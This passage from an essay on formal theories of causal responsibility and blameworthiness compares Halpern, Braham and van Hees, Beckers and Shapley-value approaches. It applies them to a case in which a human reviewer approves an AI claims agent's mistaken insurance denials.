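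Suzy's degree does change. Her throw is a single event, but showing that it was a cause requires freezing BH, so k = 1 + 1 and her degree is 1/2 even in the better model. The 2004 formula counts only variables whose values are changed, so it gives her 1 in that model unless the modeller rules out Billy's miss. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) keeps the older form, 1/(k + 1), but defines k as the size of W, which again makes her degree 1/2. Anyone who reports a degree of responsibility for a harm with a backup cause should say which version they used.

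Halpern, who invented the formula, does not treat it as final. His 2016 book *Actual Causality* presents it in a section headed "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". According to his summary, the same chapter then relates responsibility and blame to normality, the idea that some departures from what happened are more natural to imagine than others.

### Scoring the claims case

In the claims case, where Y = A × H, the agent's recommendation and the reviewer's approval are both but-for causes of a wrong denial, so the agent and the reviewer each have a degree of responsibility of 1 under every version.

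Now suppose the insurer adds a second reviewer, and a denial goes through unless both reject it. If H₁ and H₂ are the two approvals, the harm becomes Y = A × max(H₁, H₂). When both reviewers have approved, neither could have stopped the denial alone. The other's approval would have to change first, so each reviewer's degree drops to 1/2. The revised definition gives the same result, because the two approvals together form a cause with two members. The agent's degree stays at 1, because a correct recommendation would still have prevented the harm by itself.

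| Arrangement | Equation for the harm | Agent | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | Y = A × H | 1 | 1 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject to stop a denial | Y = A × max(H₁, H₂) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two reviewers, either can stop a denial | Y = A × H₁ × H₂ | 1 | 1 |
| One reviewer, with an automatic rule that would have denied the claim anyway | Y = max(A × H, R) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, R = 1 stands for the automatic rule, which also gets 1/2. This improves on the but-for test, which found no cause in that case. But the equation has the same flaw as the simple rock model. If the rule applies only to claims that are still open, it never took effect, and a model with a variable for whether it did would give the rule 0. The agent and the reviewer would then each get 1 or 1/2, depending on the version, as Suzy does.

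The second and third rows show a problem with using the degree as a measure of fault. Suppose both reviewers behave like the original one, rejecting 2% of recommendations at random and independently of each other. If both must reject, they stop 1 wrong denial in 2,500. If either can stop a denial, they stop about 1 in 25. Requiring both to reject is far worse for patients, yet it halves each reviewer's degree. With ten reviewers who must all reject, each would have a degree of 1/10. This is partly reasonable, because a reviewer who cannot stop a denial alone has less control. But the insurer could lower every reviewer's degree by hiring more reviewers under this rule, and the agent's degree would not rise to compensate.

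### How much the reviewer could have known

With one reviewer again, take someone who knows the agent's error rate and is about to approve a recommended denial. Two situations are possible. The denial is wrong with probability 0.01, and approving it then has a degree of responsibility of 1. It is right with probability 0.99, and approval then harms nobody in the sense that the case counts. The degree of blame is

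0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

If the insurer had warned the reviewer that the agent was misreading this type of claim, and that the chance of error was 30%, the reviewer's degree of blame would be 0.3. The approval, the harm to the patient and the degree of responsibility would be the same with or without the warning. Measuring blame this way has an advantage over counting causes, since most people would think worse of a reviewer who ignored a warning.

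A degree of 0.01 is small, but it covers only one approval. A reviewer who approves all 300 denials unread accumulates 300 × 0.01 = 3, which is the expected number of patients who will go untreated that day. The insurer could have made the same forecast when it decided to run the agent with a single reviewer. That decision is also a but-for cause of each harm, so it too has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each.

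When two reviewers must both reject a denial to stop it, each one's blame also depends on what the other is likely to do. If the denial is wrong, the colleague approves it 98% of the time, and the first reviewer's degree of responsibility is then 1/2. The colleague rejects it the other 2% of the time, which makes the first reviewer's approval decisive and the degree of responsibility 1. The first reviewer's degree of blame is therefore 0.01 × (0.98 × 1/2 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.0051, about half the earlier figure.

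These calculations use what the reviewer knew at the time of the decision. Once a patient has complained and an investigation has shown that the denial was wrong, the expected degree of responsibility is 1. An investigator who inadvertently uses this later knowledge makes the reviewer look a hundred times more blameworthy than the reviewer's own knowledge supports.

It is harder to decide what the reviewer should have known. A careful check catches 80% of wrong denials, and a reviewer who found an error but approved the denial anyway would have a degree of blame of 1. If the check found nothing, the chance of error and the degree of blame for approving would both fall to about 0.002, assuming that careful checks never raise false alarms. But the reviewer has time to check only 40 denials a day this carefully, so they can't be expected to have either state of knowledge about the other 260.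 The formula accepts any of these states as input, so people have to argue about working conditions before they calculate the degree of blame.

### Why the degrees are not shares

Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, so a degree of 1 for both the agent and the reviewer does not mean that each bears all the blame, or half of it. The degrees of Mr. B's voters add up to 6 when he wins 6–5 and to 11/6 when he wins 11–0. If it took both Suzy's and Billy's rocks to break a $100 bottle, each has a degree of 1, and charging each of them the price multiplied by their degree would collect $200.

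One could divide each degree by the total, but the resulting shares can depend on how many factors the model includes rather than on what anyone contributed. In the claims case, the agent and the reviewer get half each. Adding the insurer's decision to the model reduces each share to a third. The same procedure would split responsibility for the Tempe crash evenly between the driver's inattention and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's braking, if changing either one alone would have prevented it.

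The degree also takes no account of how much work each party did, only of whether each step was necessary. The agent reads the file, applies the policy and writes the recommendation, while the reviewer glances at it for 48 seconds, yet both score 1. They would still both score 1 if a person did all the analysis and the software only had to countersign.

In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If 50 kilograms are enough, each has a degree of 1/2. If the threshold is 80, the larger polluter is the only cause under the revised definition, so it has a degree of 1 and the smaller one has 0. The degrees don't match the 100 to 60 ratio of the amounts dumped in any of the three cases.

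Chockler and Halpern saw the problem and suggested a remedy. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They say that each person has a degree of 1/2, though this looks like a slip. Taking away either load would have saved the porch, so by their own formula each has 1. They then propose giving each variable a weight and defining the degree as

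wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X))

where W is the lightest set of variables that makes AC2 hold. But for a but-for cause W can be empty. The larger load then scores 900/(0 + 900) and the smaller 100/(0 + 100), which are both 1. The weights give 0.9 and 0.1 only if either load would have broken the porch alone. They don't help in the claims case either. One could weight the agent at 98 and the reviewer at 2, and each would still score 1, because neither needs anything else to change.

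Chockler and Halpern left intentions and alternative actions out of both definitions "by design". They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

Intention matters only indirectly, through what the agent believes. A child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, but probably a degree of blame of 0, since he never considered that the gun might kill. A reviewer who approves denials because there is no time to read them has the same degree of blame, 0.01 per approval, as one who approves them hoping that some patients will suffer, if both know the same error rate.

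The missing alternatives matter more for most overseers. The calculation compares approving a denial with rejecting it, and treats rejection as having no drawbacks. A reviewer could get a degree of blame of 0 by rejecting all 300 denials every day, but the insurer would then pay 297 claims that it had good reason to refuse.

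## How do alternatives and their cost affect blameworthiness?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a measure of blameworthiness that, unlike Halpern's 2004 measure with Chockler, accounts for the cost of the alternatives. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. The new measure therefore starts with how much an action raised the probability of a harm compared with an alternative, then reduces the blame according to how much more the alternative would have cost.

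### The formula

Let a be what the agent did, a′ something else the agent could have done, and φ the harm. Pr([a]φ) is the probability, before the agent acts, that doing a will lead to φ. The rise in probability is

δ = max(0, Pr([a]φ) − Pr([a′]φ))

which is 0 if the alternative would have been just as risky or riskier. The *degree of blameworthiness* of a relative to a′ is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

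Here c(a) is the expected cost of doing a, measured in utility. Costs can include time, mental effort, emotional strain and danger, and whoever builds the model decides which consequences count. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives.

N is a number larger than the cost of any action open to the agent, and it determines how much cost can reduce blameworthiness. If the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and blameworthiness is not reduced. If it would have cost more by half of N, blameworthiness is halved. As N grows, the fraction approaches 1 for every alternative, so cost has less effect. For Bob, δ is 1, but if N is barely above the cost of dying, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

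An alternative makes an agent blameworthy for a harm only if it would have made that particular harm less likely. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever can't save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. An agent who doesn't pull the lever has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it costs nothing, 0.8 for the sixth.

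The measure is based only on what could be expected at the time of the decision, so a reviewer who approves a denial unread is equally blameworthy whether the denial turns out to be right or wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat whether the approval caused any harm as a separate question, to be settled by the definition of an actual cause.

### The reviewer and the insurer

In the claims case, approving a recommended denial unread carries a 0.01 risk that a patient will wrongly go untreated. A careful check would catch 80% of the errors and leave a risk of 0.002, so δ = 0.008. Suppose that the extra cost of the check to the reviewer is 0.75N. The reviewer's blameworthiness is then

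0.008 × (N − 0.75N)/N = 0.008 × 0.25 = 0.002

The insurer could have achieved the same reduction by hiring six or seven more reviewers, enough to check every denial. Suppose that this would have cost it an extra 0.2N per denial. Its blameworthiness is

0.008 × (N − 0.2N)/N = 0.008 × 0.8 = 0.0064

Both costs are assumptions, based on the idea that the reviewer would have to give up unpaid evenings while the insurer would only have to pay ordinary wages. If they are roughly right, the insurer is about three times as blameworthy as the reviewer for the same denial, even though both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Blameworthiness can rank the organisation that set the working conditions above the person who had to work under them, in this case because the insurer could have prevented the harm at a lower cost.

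Assigning every check the same cost is a simplification. The reviewer has time for 40 careful checks in a working day, and the only cost of these is effort. If that cost is 0.1N, skipping one of the 40 has a blameworthiness of 0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072, which is higher than the insurer's figure. A reviewer who watches television all day therefore can't claim the same reduction in blame for those 40 checks as an overworked reviewer.

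The reviewer could also reject denials unread, which reduces the risk to 0, so δ is the full 0.01. If only the reviewer's time counts as a cost, rejecting has no cost and the reviewer's blameworthiness rises to 0.01. It stays at 0.002 only if rejecting costs at least 0.8N, perhaps because the modeller counts the claims that the insurer would wrongly pay, or the job that the reviewer would soon lose. Counting these is reasonable, but the formula doesn't require it. Because the definition takes the highest value, adding an alternative can raise an agent's blameworthiness but never lower it.

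### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. To test this, one fixes the outcome at whatever the action would have produced and checks whether some other action would then be at least as good for the agent. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death under their definition. But they did not intend it, because they would have pulled the lever even if the person on the side track had been going to survive.

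A reviewer who approves denials to save time would still approve them if doing so made no difference to the patients, and so does not intend the harm. A reviewer who approves them only to make patients suffer would have no reason to do so if the patients' fate were already settled, and so does intend it. The two are equally blameworthy if checking would cost them the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say it is unclear how to combine blameworthiness with intention, so they keep the two as separate parts of moral responsibility. They also concede that other people might use a word closer to "responsibility" for what they call "blameworthiness".

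### Avoiding the harm or avoiding a part in it

Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), look for a different kind of alternative, one that would have made the agent less likely to *cause* the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The person chose the action autonomously.
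- The action was a cause of the outcome by the *NESS test*, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". This means that some set of conditions, all of which actually held, was enough to guarantee the outcome, and would not have been enough without the action.
- The person had a reasonable alternative with a higher *avoidance potential*.

The NESS test works well when there are more causes than an outcome needs. In an example from Braham and van Hees's 2009 draft, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though two would have been enough. No single walker was needed, but each belongs to a pair that could have lifted the trunk and could not have done so without that walker. All three are therefore causes of the rescue under the test.

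The avoidance potential of an action measures how well it keeps the agent from being a cause. The draft counts the combinations of other people's choices, among those one could expect from rational people, in which the agent does not cause the outcome. In a later paper, Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, put the condition in terms of probability. An agent who did a had a suitable alternative if, for some reasonable a′,

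Pr(a′ causes φ) < Pr(a causes φ)

For Braham and van Hees, cost helps determine whether an alternative counts as reasonable, but it does not reduce responsibility by degrees. A driver who surrenders his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. Someone who takes a gas-guzzling car out for fun could reasonably have stayed at home, unlike a man driving his wife, who is in labour, to hospital. Braham and van Hees leave the standard of reasonableness to other theories.

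A threshold fits the reviewer's case quite well, since it is reasonable to expect someone to check 40 denials in a day but not 300. But a threshold only settles whether someone is responsible, not how much. Braham and van Hees say in the draft that they do not assign amounts of responsibility, though they think avoidance potential would be a natural basis for doing so. As it stands, both the reviewer and the insurer can be responsible under their theory, but there is no way to determine which is more responsible.

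### The certain firing squad

The two approaches differ when a harm is going to happen anyway. In a firing squad of ten where every rifle is loaded and every marksman is sure that the others will fire, no single marksman's choice changes the prisoner's probability of dying, which is 1. So δ is 0, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives all ten a blameworthiness of 0. For Braham and van Hees, all ten are responsible, because each could have held his fire and so made sure that he was not a cause of the death.

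In a similar case, Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if the candidate loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for the result if the army is certain to succeed, but they add that nobody could really be certain of that. Any doubt makes his blameworthiness positive, though it may be tiny. They are less comfortable that fishermen who each expect the others to overfish can each get much less than an equal share of the blame. They suggest also judging such a group as if it were a single agent.

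The same thing can happen to overseers in the arrangement where two reviewers must both reject a denial to stop it. Each knows that the other approves 98% of the time. If one of them rejects, the risk to the patient is still 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so approving raises it by only 0.0002. That is a fiftieth of the rise for a reviewer working alone, even before any discount for cost. (The degree of blame for the same approval was 0.0051.) Each reviewer is therefore nearly blameless because the other is careless, yet if both checked carefully and missed errors independently, they would together stop 64% of the wrong denials.

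Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, also measure responsibility by increases in probability, but they refuse to assign probabilities to what other people will do. One of their reasons is that such probabilities would allow excuses they want to rule out, presumably including "My colleague would have approved it anyway."

### Beckers's combination

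Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses both tests but gives priority to the probability of the harm. An agent who did a is responsible for φ if a caused φ and, by the agent's own probabilities, some alternative a′ satisfies one of these:

1. Pr([a]φ) > Pr([a′]φ)
2. Pr([a]φ) = Pr([a′]φ) and Pr(a causes φ) > Pr(a′ causes φ)

The first condition resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ without the cost. The second covers the firing squad case, where no marksman could have made the death less likely, but each could have avoided causing it without making it more likely.

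Beckers then defines a degree of responsibility:

d = (rise in the probability of the harm) + α × (rise in the probability of causing it)

The measure compares the agent's action with the one that makes the harm least likely. If several actions tie, it uses the one least likely to cause the harm. A negative second term counts as 0. The constant α sets how much taking part matters, and Beckers does not give it a value. Each marksman gets a degree of α. Each of the two reviewers gets 0.0002 + 0.01α, so taking part is the larger component whenever α is above 0.02.

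Beckers argues for giving priority to the probability of the harm with an example in which a bomb goes off if either of two assassins turns on his switch. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second turns on his own, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. The first assassin in fact leaves his switch off, so the second causes the explosion.

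By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the rise is 0.4, and the second assassin is clearly to blame. He is not to blame under Braham and van Hees's third condition, because leaving his switch off would have made him more likely to be a cause of the explosion. One of the bomb's detonators fires only when the first switch is on and the second is off, so he could have been a cause either way, with probability 0.4 if his switch was on and 0.6 if it was off.

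That bad result comes from an odd feature of the bomb. The detonator in question is redundant, because another one fires whenever the first switch is on. Without it, the bomb would explode in the same circumstances, but the second assassin could not cause an explosion by leaving his switch off. He would then be responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. Their framework links people's choices directly to outcomes and does not represent detonators, so the example mainly shows that their condition can give the wrong result when combined with a more detailed causal model.

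Beckers also replaces the definition of a cause. He points out that in the case where A loads a gun that B never fires, Halpern's revised definition again makes the loading part of a cause if C shoots only because B does not. Chains of NESS causes can make a man who did not shoot a cause of a death, because his bullet would have knocked the victim out of the way of someone else's bullet. Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* test avoids both results. It also requires that some different action would not have caused the outcome by the same route.

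Beckers deliberately omits cost from this account, treating responsibility as a weaker notion that comes before blame and leaving cost to a theory of blame. For a reviewer working alone, the comparison is therefore with rejecting the denial unread, which gives a degree of 0.01 + 0.01α however little time the reviewer had. This degree is a poor measure of an overseer's fault unless it is adjusted for cost.

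Both rival theories also require that the action actually caused the harm, so a person can escape blame by luck. Dean McHugh's 2020 lecture slides on moral responsibility describe a committee of two whose motions need both votes to pass. The secretary opens the chief executive's envelope, finds a "no" and declares the motion lost without opening the chair's envelope, which also contains a "no". The motion's defeat bankrupts the company. The chair's unread vote seems not to have caused the bankruptcy, yet the chair seems as responsible as the chief executive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness avoids this problem because it depends only on what the chair could expect when voting.

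### What the overseer should have believed

The measure's dependence on the reviewer's expectations creates a different difficulty. A reviewer who sincerely believes that the AI never makes a mistake assigns probability 0 to a denial being wrong, so δ is 0 for every approval, and the reviewer is blameless whatever a check would have cost. An insurer could therefore clear its whole staff of blame by persuading them that the AI was perfect.

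Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that their formula, like the degree of blame, can use the beliefs the agent should have had. A man who drives after several beers may honestly think an accident is unlikely, but they would not base his blameworthiness on that estimate. Whether to use the agent's actual beliefs or the beliefs the agent should have had is a moral question that calculation cannot settle.

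Judging people by what they actually believed and judging them by what they should have believed give different answers only when they ought to have known better. In those cases, judging by actual belief excuses people for not knowing. That standard still has some appeal, because people can act only on what they think is true. Vallentyne (2008), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch that has been secretly rigged to a bomb, and who is not responsible for the explosion. A standard of required belief gives the same answer, because nobody should have expected a bomb.

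Someone who bases blame on the reviewer's actual beliefs could blame the reviewer for the earlier failure to read the error reports instead of for approving the denial. This works if the reviewer had doubts at that point and preferred not to find out, but a reviewer who sincerely had no doubts would have seen no reason to read the reports either. Blaming that reviewer requires saying at some stage what they should have believed.

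Under required belief, it also matters who had the information. If the insurer published the 1% error rate and the reviewer ignored it, the reviewer's blameworthiness goes back up to 0.002. If the insurer hid the rate and told its staff that the agent was reliable, the reviewer may have had good reason to put the risk near 0. The reviewer is then almost blameless, while the insurer, which had the records, stays at 0.0064.

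The rival theories do not settle the standard either. Beckers's definition uses the agent's own probabilities, and the earlier slides *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers 2019) leave "reasonable" agent models for future work. Braham and van Hees's draft assumes that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which choices and is unsure only of what the others will choose. A mistaken belief that the AI is infallible fits this framework only if the AI is treated as another player.

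### Who sets N?

Costs, like beliefs, can be judged by the agent's actual standard or by a required one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take costs from the agent's utility function, so a reviewer who loathes checking files has a higher cost and gets less blame than one who doesn't mind it. A reasonable person's costs would be a fairer basis, but they admit that people will not agree on what those are. Someone also has to choose N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect to vary with the situation.

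To see how much depends on N, put the reviewer's cost at 12 units, one for each minute of a careful check, and the insurer's at 3.2 on the same scale. An N of 16 then gives the earlier results. The table shows what other values do, comparing approval with a careful check:

| N | Reviewer | Insurer | Insurer's figure divided by reviewer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0060 | 18.6 |
| 16 | 0.0020 | 0.0064 | 3.2 |
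| 120 | 0.0072 | 0.0078 | 1.1 |
| No discount | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 1 |

One response is to fix N in a professional code or contract before any harm occurs, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to suit a particular defendant. Another is to report δ alone as an upper limit, since no choice of N can raise the reviewer's blameworthiness above 0.008 on this comparison. A third is to rely only on how the parties rank. When two parties could have achieved the same reduction in risk, the one with the lower cost is more blameworthy under any N that applies to both. The insurer is therefore more to blame than the reviewer, provided a company's costs can be compared with a person's. The ranking does not show how much more, and the ratio in the table runs from 1 to almost 19.

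## Can blame be split into shares that add up?

We can know that the insurer is more blameworthy than the reviewer without knowing whether the reviewer bears a tenth of the blame or nearly half. Shares like these need a common total, which neither the degree of responsibility nor the degree of blameworthiness provides. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) first calculates the blameworthiness of everyone involved as a group, then divides that figure among the members.

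### Blaming the group

In their overfishing example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman is almost blameless when judged individually, because each expects the others to overfish anyway, but together they could have saved the fish.

A group's alternatives are ways of coordinating. The fishermen could lobby for a legal limit on catches, install sensors, or fine anyone who takes too much. Friedenberg and Halpern describe each option by the probability of harm it would lead to and by its cost. Let p be the probability of the harm as things stood, and p′ the probability if the group G had coordinated in some way. The group's blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

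gb(G) = max(0, p − p′) × (N − max(c′ − c, 0)) / N

where c and c′ are the group's expected costs without and with the coordination. As in the individual formula, N sets how much cost counts, and one takes the highest value over all the alternatives. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating costs almost N and the group is nearly blameless. If a cheap fine would have worked, the group's blameworthiness is close to 1.

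This removes an excuse from the two reviewers who must both reject a denial to stop it. If one checks carefully while the other approves 98% of everything, the risk to the patient falls by only 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.00016. If both check carefully, it falls from 0.01 to 0.0036. Leaving costs aside, the pair has a blameworthiness of 0.0064. Half of that, 0.0032, is 20 times the blameworthiness of either reviewer judged alone.

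### The Shapley value

Halving works for two identical reviewers, but most groups are less even. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, and credit each with whatever their arrival adds to the group's value. Then average over every possible order of joining. For member i of a group of n,

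share(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other members, including the empty set. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the set's value, here its blameworthiness. The factorial fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two members, i's share is half the value of i alone plus half the value i adds once the other has joined.

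Friedenberg and Halpern justify the formula by three axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: swapping people's names changes nothing, so two people in the same position get the same share.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if someone adds at least as much to every possible group in one scenario as in another, their share is at least as large in the first.

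The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who dislikes the result has to reject one of them. Efficiency is the obvious candidate. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine and cannot be divided among them. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject efficiency.

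They also work through an example in which a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, so it fails. One of the five thought that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that members could raise everyone's chances by applying social pressure. She also thought that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. Given her beliefs and costs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. For a second member, who had the same beliefs but a cost of only 500 units for changing her vote, the committee's blameworthiness is still 0.390 and her own is 0.120. A member who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others.

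Each of these figures comes from a different member's beliefs and costs, but the shares add up only if they are all calculated from the same ones. This is an obstacle for AI oversight because a developer usually knows far more about a system's errors than the overseer does. To get shares that add up, someone has to choose one point of view for both, such as that of a well-informed outsider.

### Looking forward and looking back

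Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, also use the Shapley value, but they separate the power people had beforehand from their part in what then happened. They represent events as a game tree, which records who moves when and what each player can tell apart at that point. A group of players can be responsible for a harm in three ways:

- *Forward*: from the start, the group could have made sure that the harm did not happen, whatever anyone else did.
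- *Strategically backward*: at some point in the actual course of events, the group could still have made sure of this, given what its members knew.
- *Causally backward*: given what everyone else in fact did, different choices by the group would have prevented the harm, whether or not its members knew it.

Only the smallest groups that pass a test count as responsible. A group has a value of 1 if it contains one of these groups and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value then uses these values to calculate each individual's share of the blame.

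In a firing squad with one live rifle among ten, each marksman has forward and strategic responsibility of 1/10, while the man with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame and degree of responsibility, respectively, give the same numbers. The methods give different results when someone belongs to several of the smallest groups that could prevent the outcome. In one of Baier and colleagues' games, players 1 and 3 could together prevent the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. Counting the changes needed gives all three players a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value gives player 3 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, because player 3 is needed in both pairs.

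In another of their examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at a scene with three badly injured people. Each bystander can save one person. The first and third help, the second and fourth walk on, and one victim dies. Baier and colleagues give the fourth bystander a strategic share of 1, since he alone could be sure that his help would prevent a death. This looks like a mistake, because by their own definition the second and third bystanders together could also have ensured that nobody died. Counting that pair gives the fourth bystander 2/3 and the second and third 1/6 each. Under the causal test, if nobody's choice depended on anyone else's, the second and fourth get 1/2 each.

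An overseer is often in the position of the fourth bystander, who acts after everyone else has chosen. A strategic measure assigns most of the blame to the person in that position, and less to people whose earlier precautions would have helped but could not have guaranteed safety. Someone who applied the measure to an accident without noticing this could create a moral crumple zone even if the calculations were correct.

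In the simple model of the claims case, where Y = A × H, all three tests assign 1/2 each to the reviewer and the agent. The agent could have recommended payment, and the reviewer could have rejected the denial. The tests don't account for how unlikely the reviewer was to reject the denial that should have been rejected.

### Harm that nobody could have prevented

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds probabilities. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Only one car needed to stop to avoid the crash, so if both had braked, the chance of avoiding it would have been 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

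The first car's share is half of 0.8 plus half of what it adds to the second car (0.88 − 0.4), or 0.64. The second car's share is half of 0.4 plus half of what it adds to the first (0.88 − 0.8), or 0.24. Mu and Najib calculate from the probability of a crash when everyone outside a group does their best to avoid one, which gives the same shares. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1, and Mu and Najib call this total the *attributable value*. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and nobody is blamed for it.

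Both cars did the same thing, yet the one with better grip gets more than twice the responsibility. That makes sense for a measure of who could have prevented the crash, but it would be harsh as a measure of blame if the drivers of two such cars did not know how well either would stop. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

How responsibility is measured before it is divided also matters. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, measured causal responsibility in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by counting possible histories, by adding up their probabilities, and by using entropy. The three methods gave different results.

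### Dividing a wrong denial

Now take a wrong denial in the claims case and two players, the reviewer and the developer. Let a group's value be the chance that it could have prevented the denial. A reviewer who checks 40 denials a day with care stops about 10.7% of the wrong ones, or roughly 0.1. Suppose that better testing by the developer would have prevented 60% of them, and that the two chances are independent. Together they could have prevented

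1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64

The shares are then

Reviewer: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × (0.64 − 0.6) = 0.07

Developer: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.64 − 0.1) = 0.57

The reviewer carries 0.07 of 0.64, or 11%. Now suppose that an investigator forgets about the workload and assumes that the reviewer could have checked every denial carefully. The reviewer's chance of preventing the harm becomes 0.8, and the result turns round:

| Assumption about the reviewer | Reviewer alone could prevent | Both could prevent | Reviewer's share | Developer's share | Reviewer's part of the total |
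|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check 40 denials a day | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 11% |
| Time to check all 300 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 61% |

The axioms hold in both rows. Whether the reviewer is a minor party or the main culprit depends on a judgment about what one person could have done in eight hours, and the investigator has to make that judgment before the formula is useful.

The independence assumption matters much less. Each player's share is their own chance of prevention minus half of the overlap, which is the set of denials that either of them could have prevented alone. The reviewer's part of the total blame is 8% if the reviewer could catch only errors that better testing would also have removed, and 14% if there were no overlap. If the workload is ignored, varying the overlap in the same way puts the reviewer's part between 60% and 63%.

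A deeper reason to doubt independence is that an AI system can influence a person's intermediate judgments as well as the final product, which makes the two contributions hard to separate by looking at the output (*When No One Owns the Judgment*, 2026). A recommendation to deny might make a reviewer less likely to see what is wrong with the claim. In that case the developer is partly responsible for the reviewer's 0.1, and dividing 0.64 more carefully will not reveal this.

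### Adding the insurer

In the table, taking the workload into account lowers the total from 0.92 to 0.64. The missing 0.28 is assigned to no one, because the insurer, which set the workload, is not one of the players. Adding the insurer restores the 0.28 to the total, but who receives it depends on what the insurer could have done.

If the insurer's only option was to give this reviewer enough time to check every denial, that alone would have prevented nothing, because the reviewer would still have had to do the checking. The shares are then 0.43 for the developer, 0.28 for the reviewer and 0.21 for the insurer. If the insurer could instead have hired a separate team to check everything, and the reviewer's own checks would have added nothing to the team's, the shares are 0.53 for the insurer, 0.35 for the developer and 0.04 for the reviewer.

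The first result is hard to defend. Including the insurer, which set the workload, quadruples the reviewer's share from 0.07 to 0.28, because the Shapley value splits the benefit of extra time equally between the insurer, who could have provided it, and the reviewer, who could have used it. The reviewer is therefore blamed for failing to use time that nobody offered. One could avoid this by limiting the reviewer's duty to the 40 checks that fit into the actual working day, but then the reviewer's share would depend on a prior judgment about duties, which the Shapley value would only reflect.

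### Does it over-blame the biggest contributor?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, make a different complaint, that the Shapley value gives more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's intuitions about working together. They do not demonstrate this, but cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which is about using the Shapley value to explain a model's predictions, not blame.

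In the calculations above, "contributing" means being able to prevent the harm. The developer's share is 89% because better testing would have prevented 60% of the wrong denials, and it would still be 89% if the agent did hardly any of the work. The complaint would be serious if the Shapley value rewarded people for doing less work, but here it assigns the most blame to the party that could have prevented the most harm, which is not obviously unfair.

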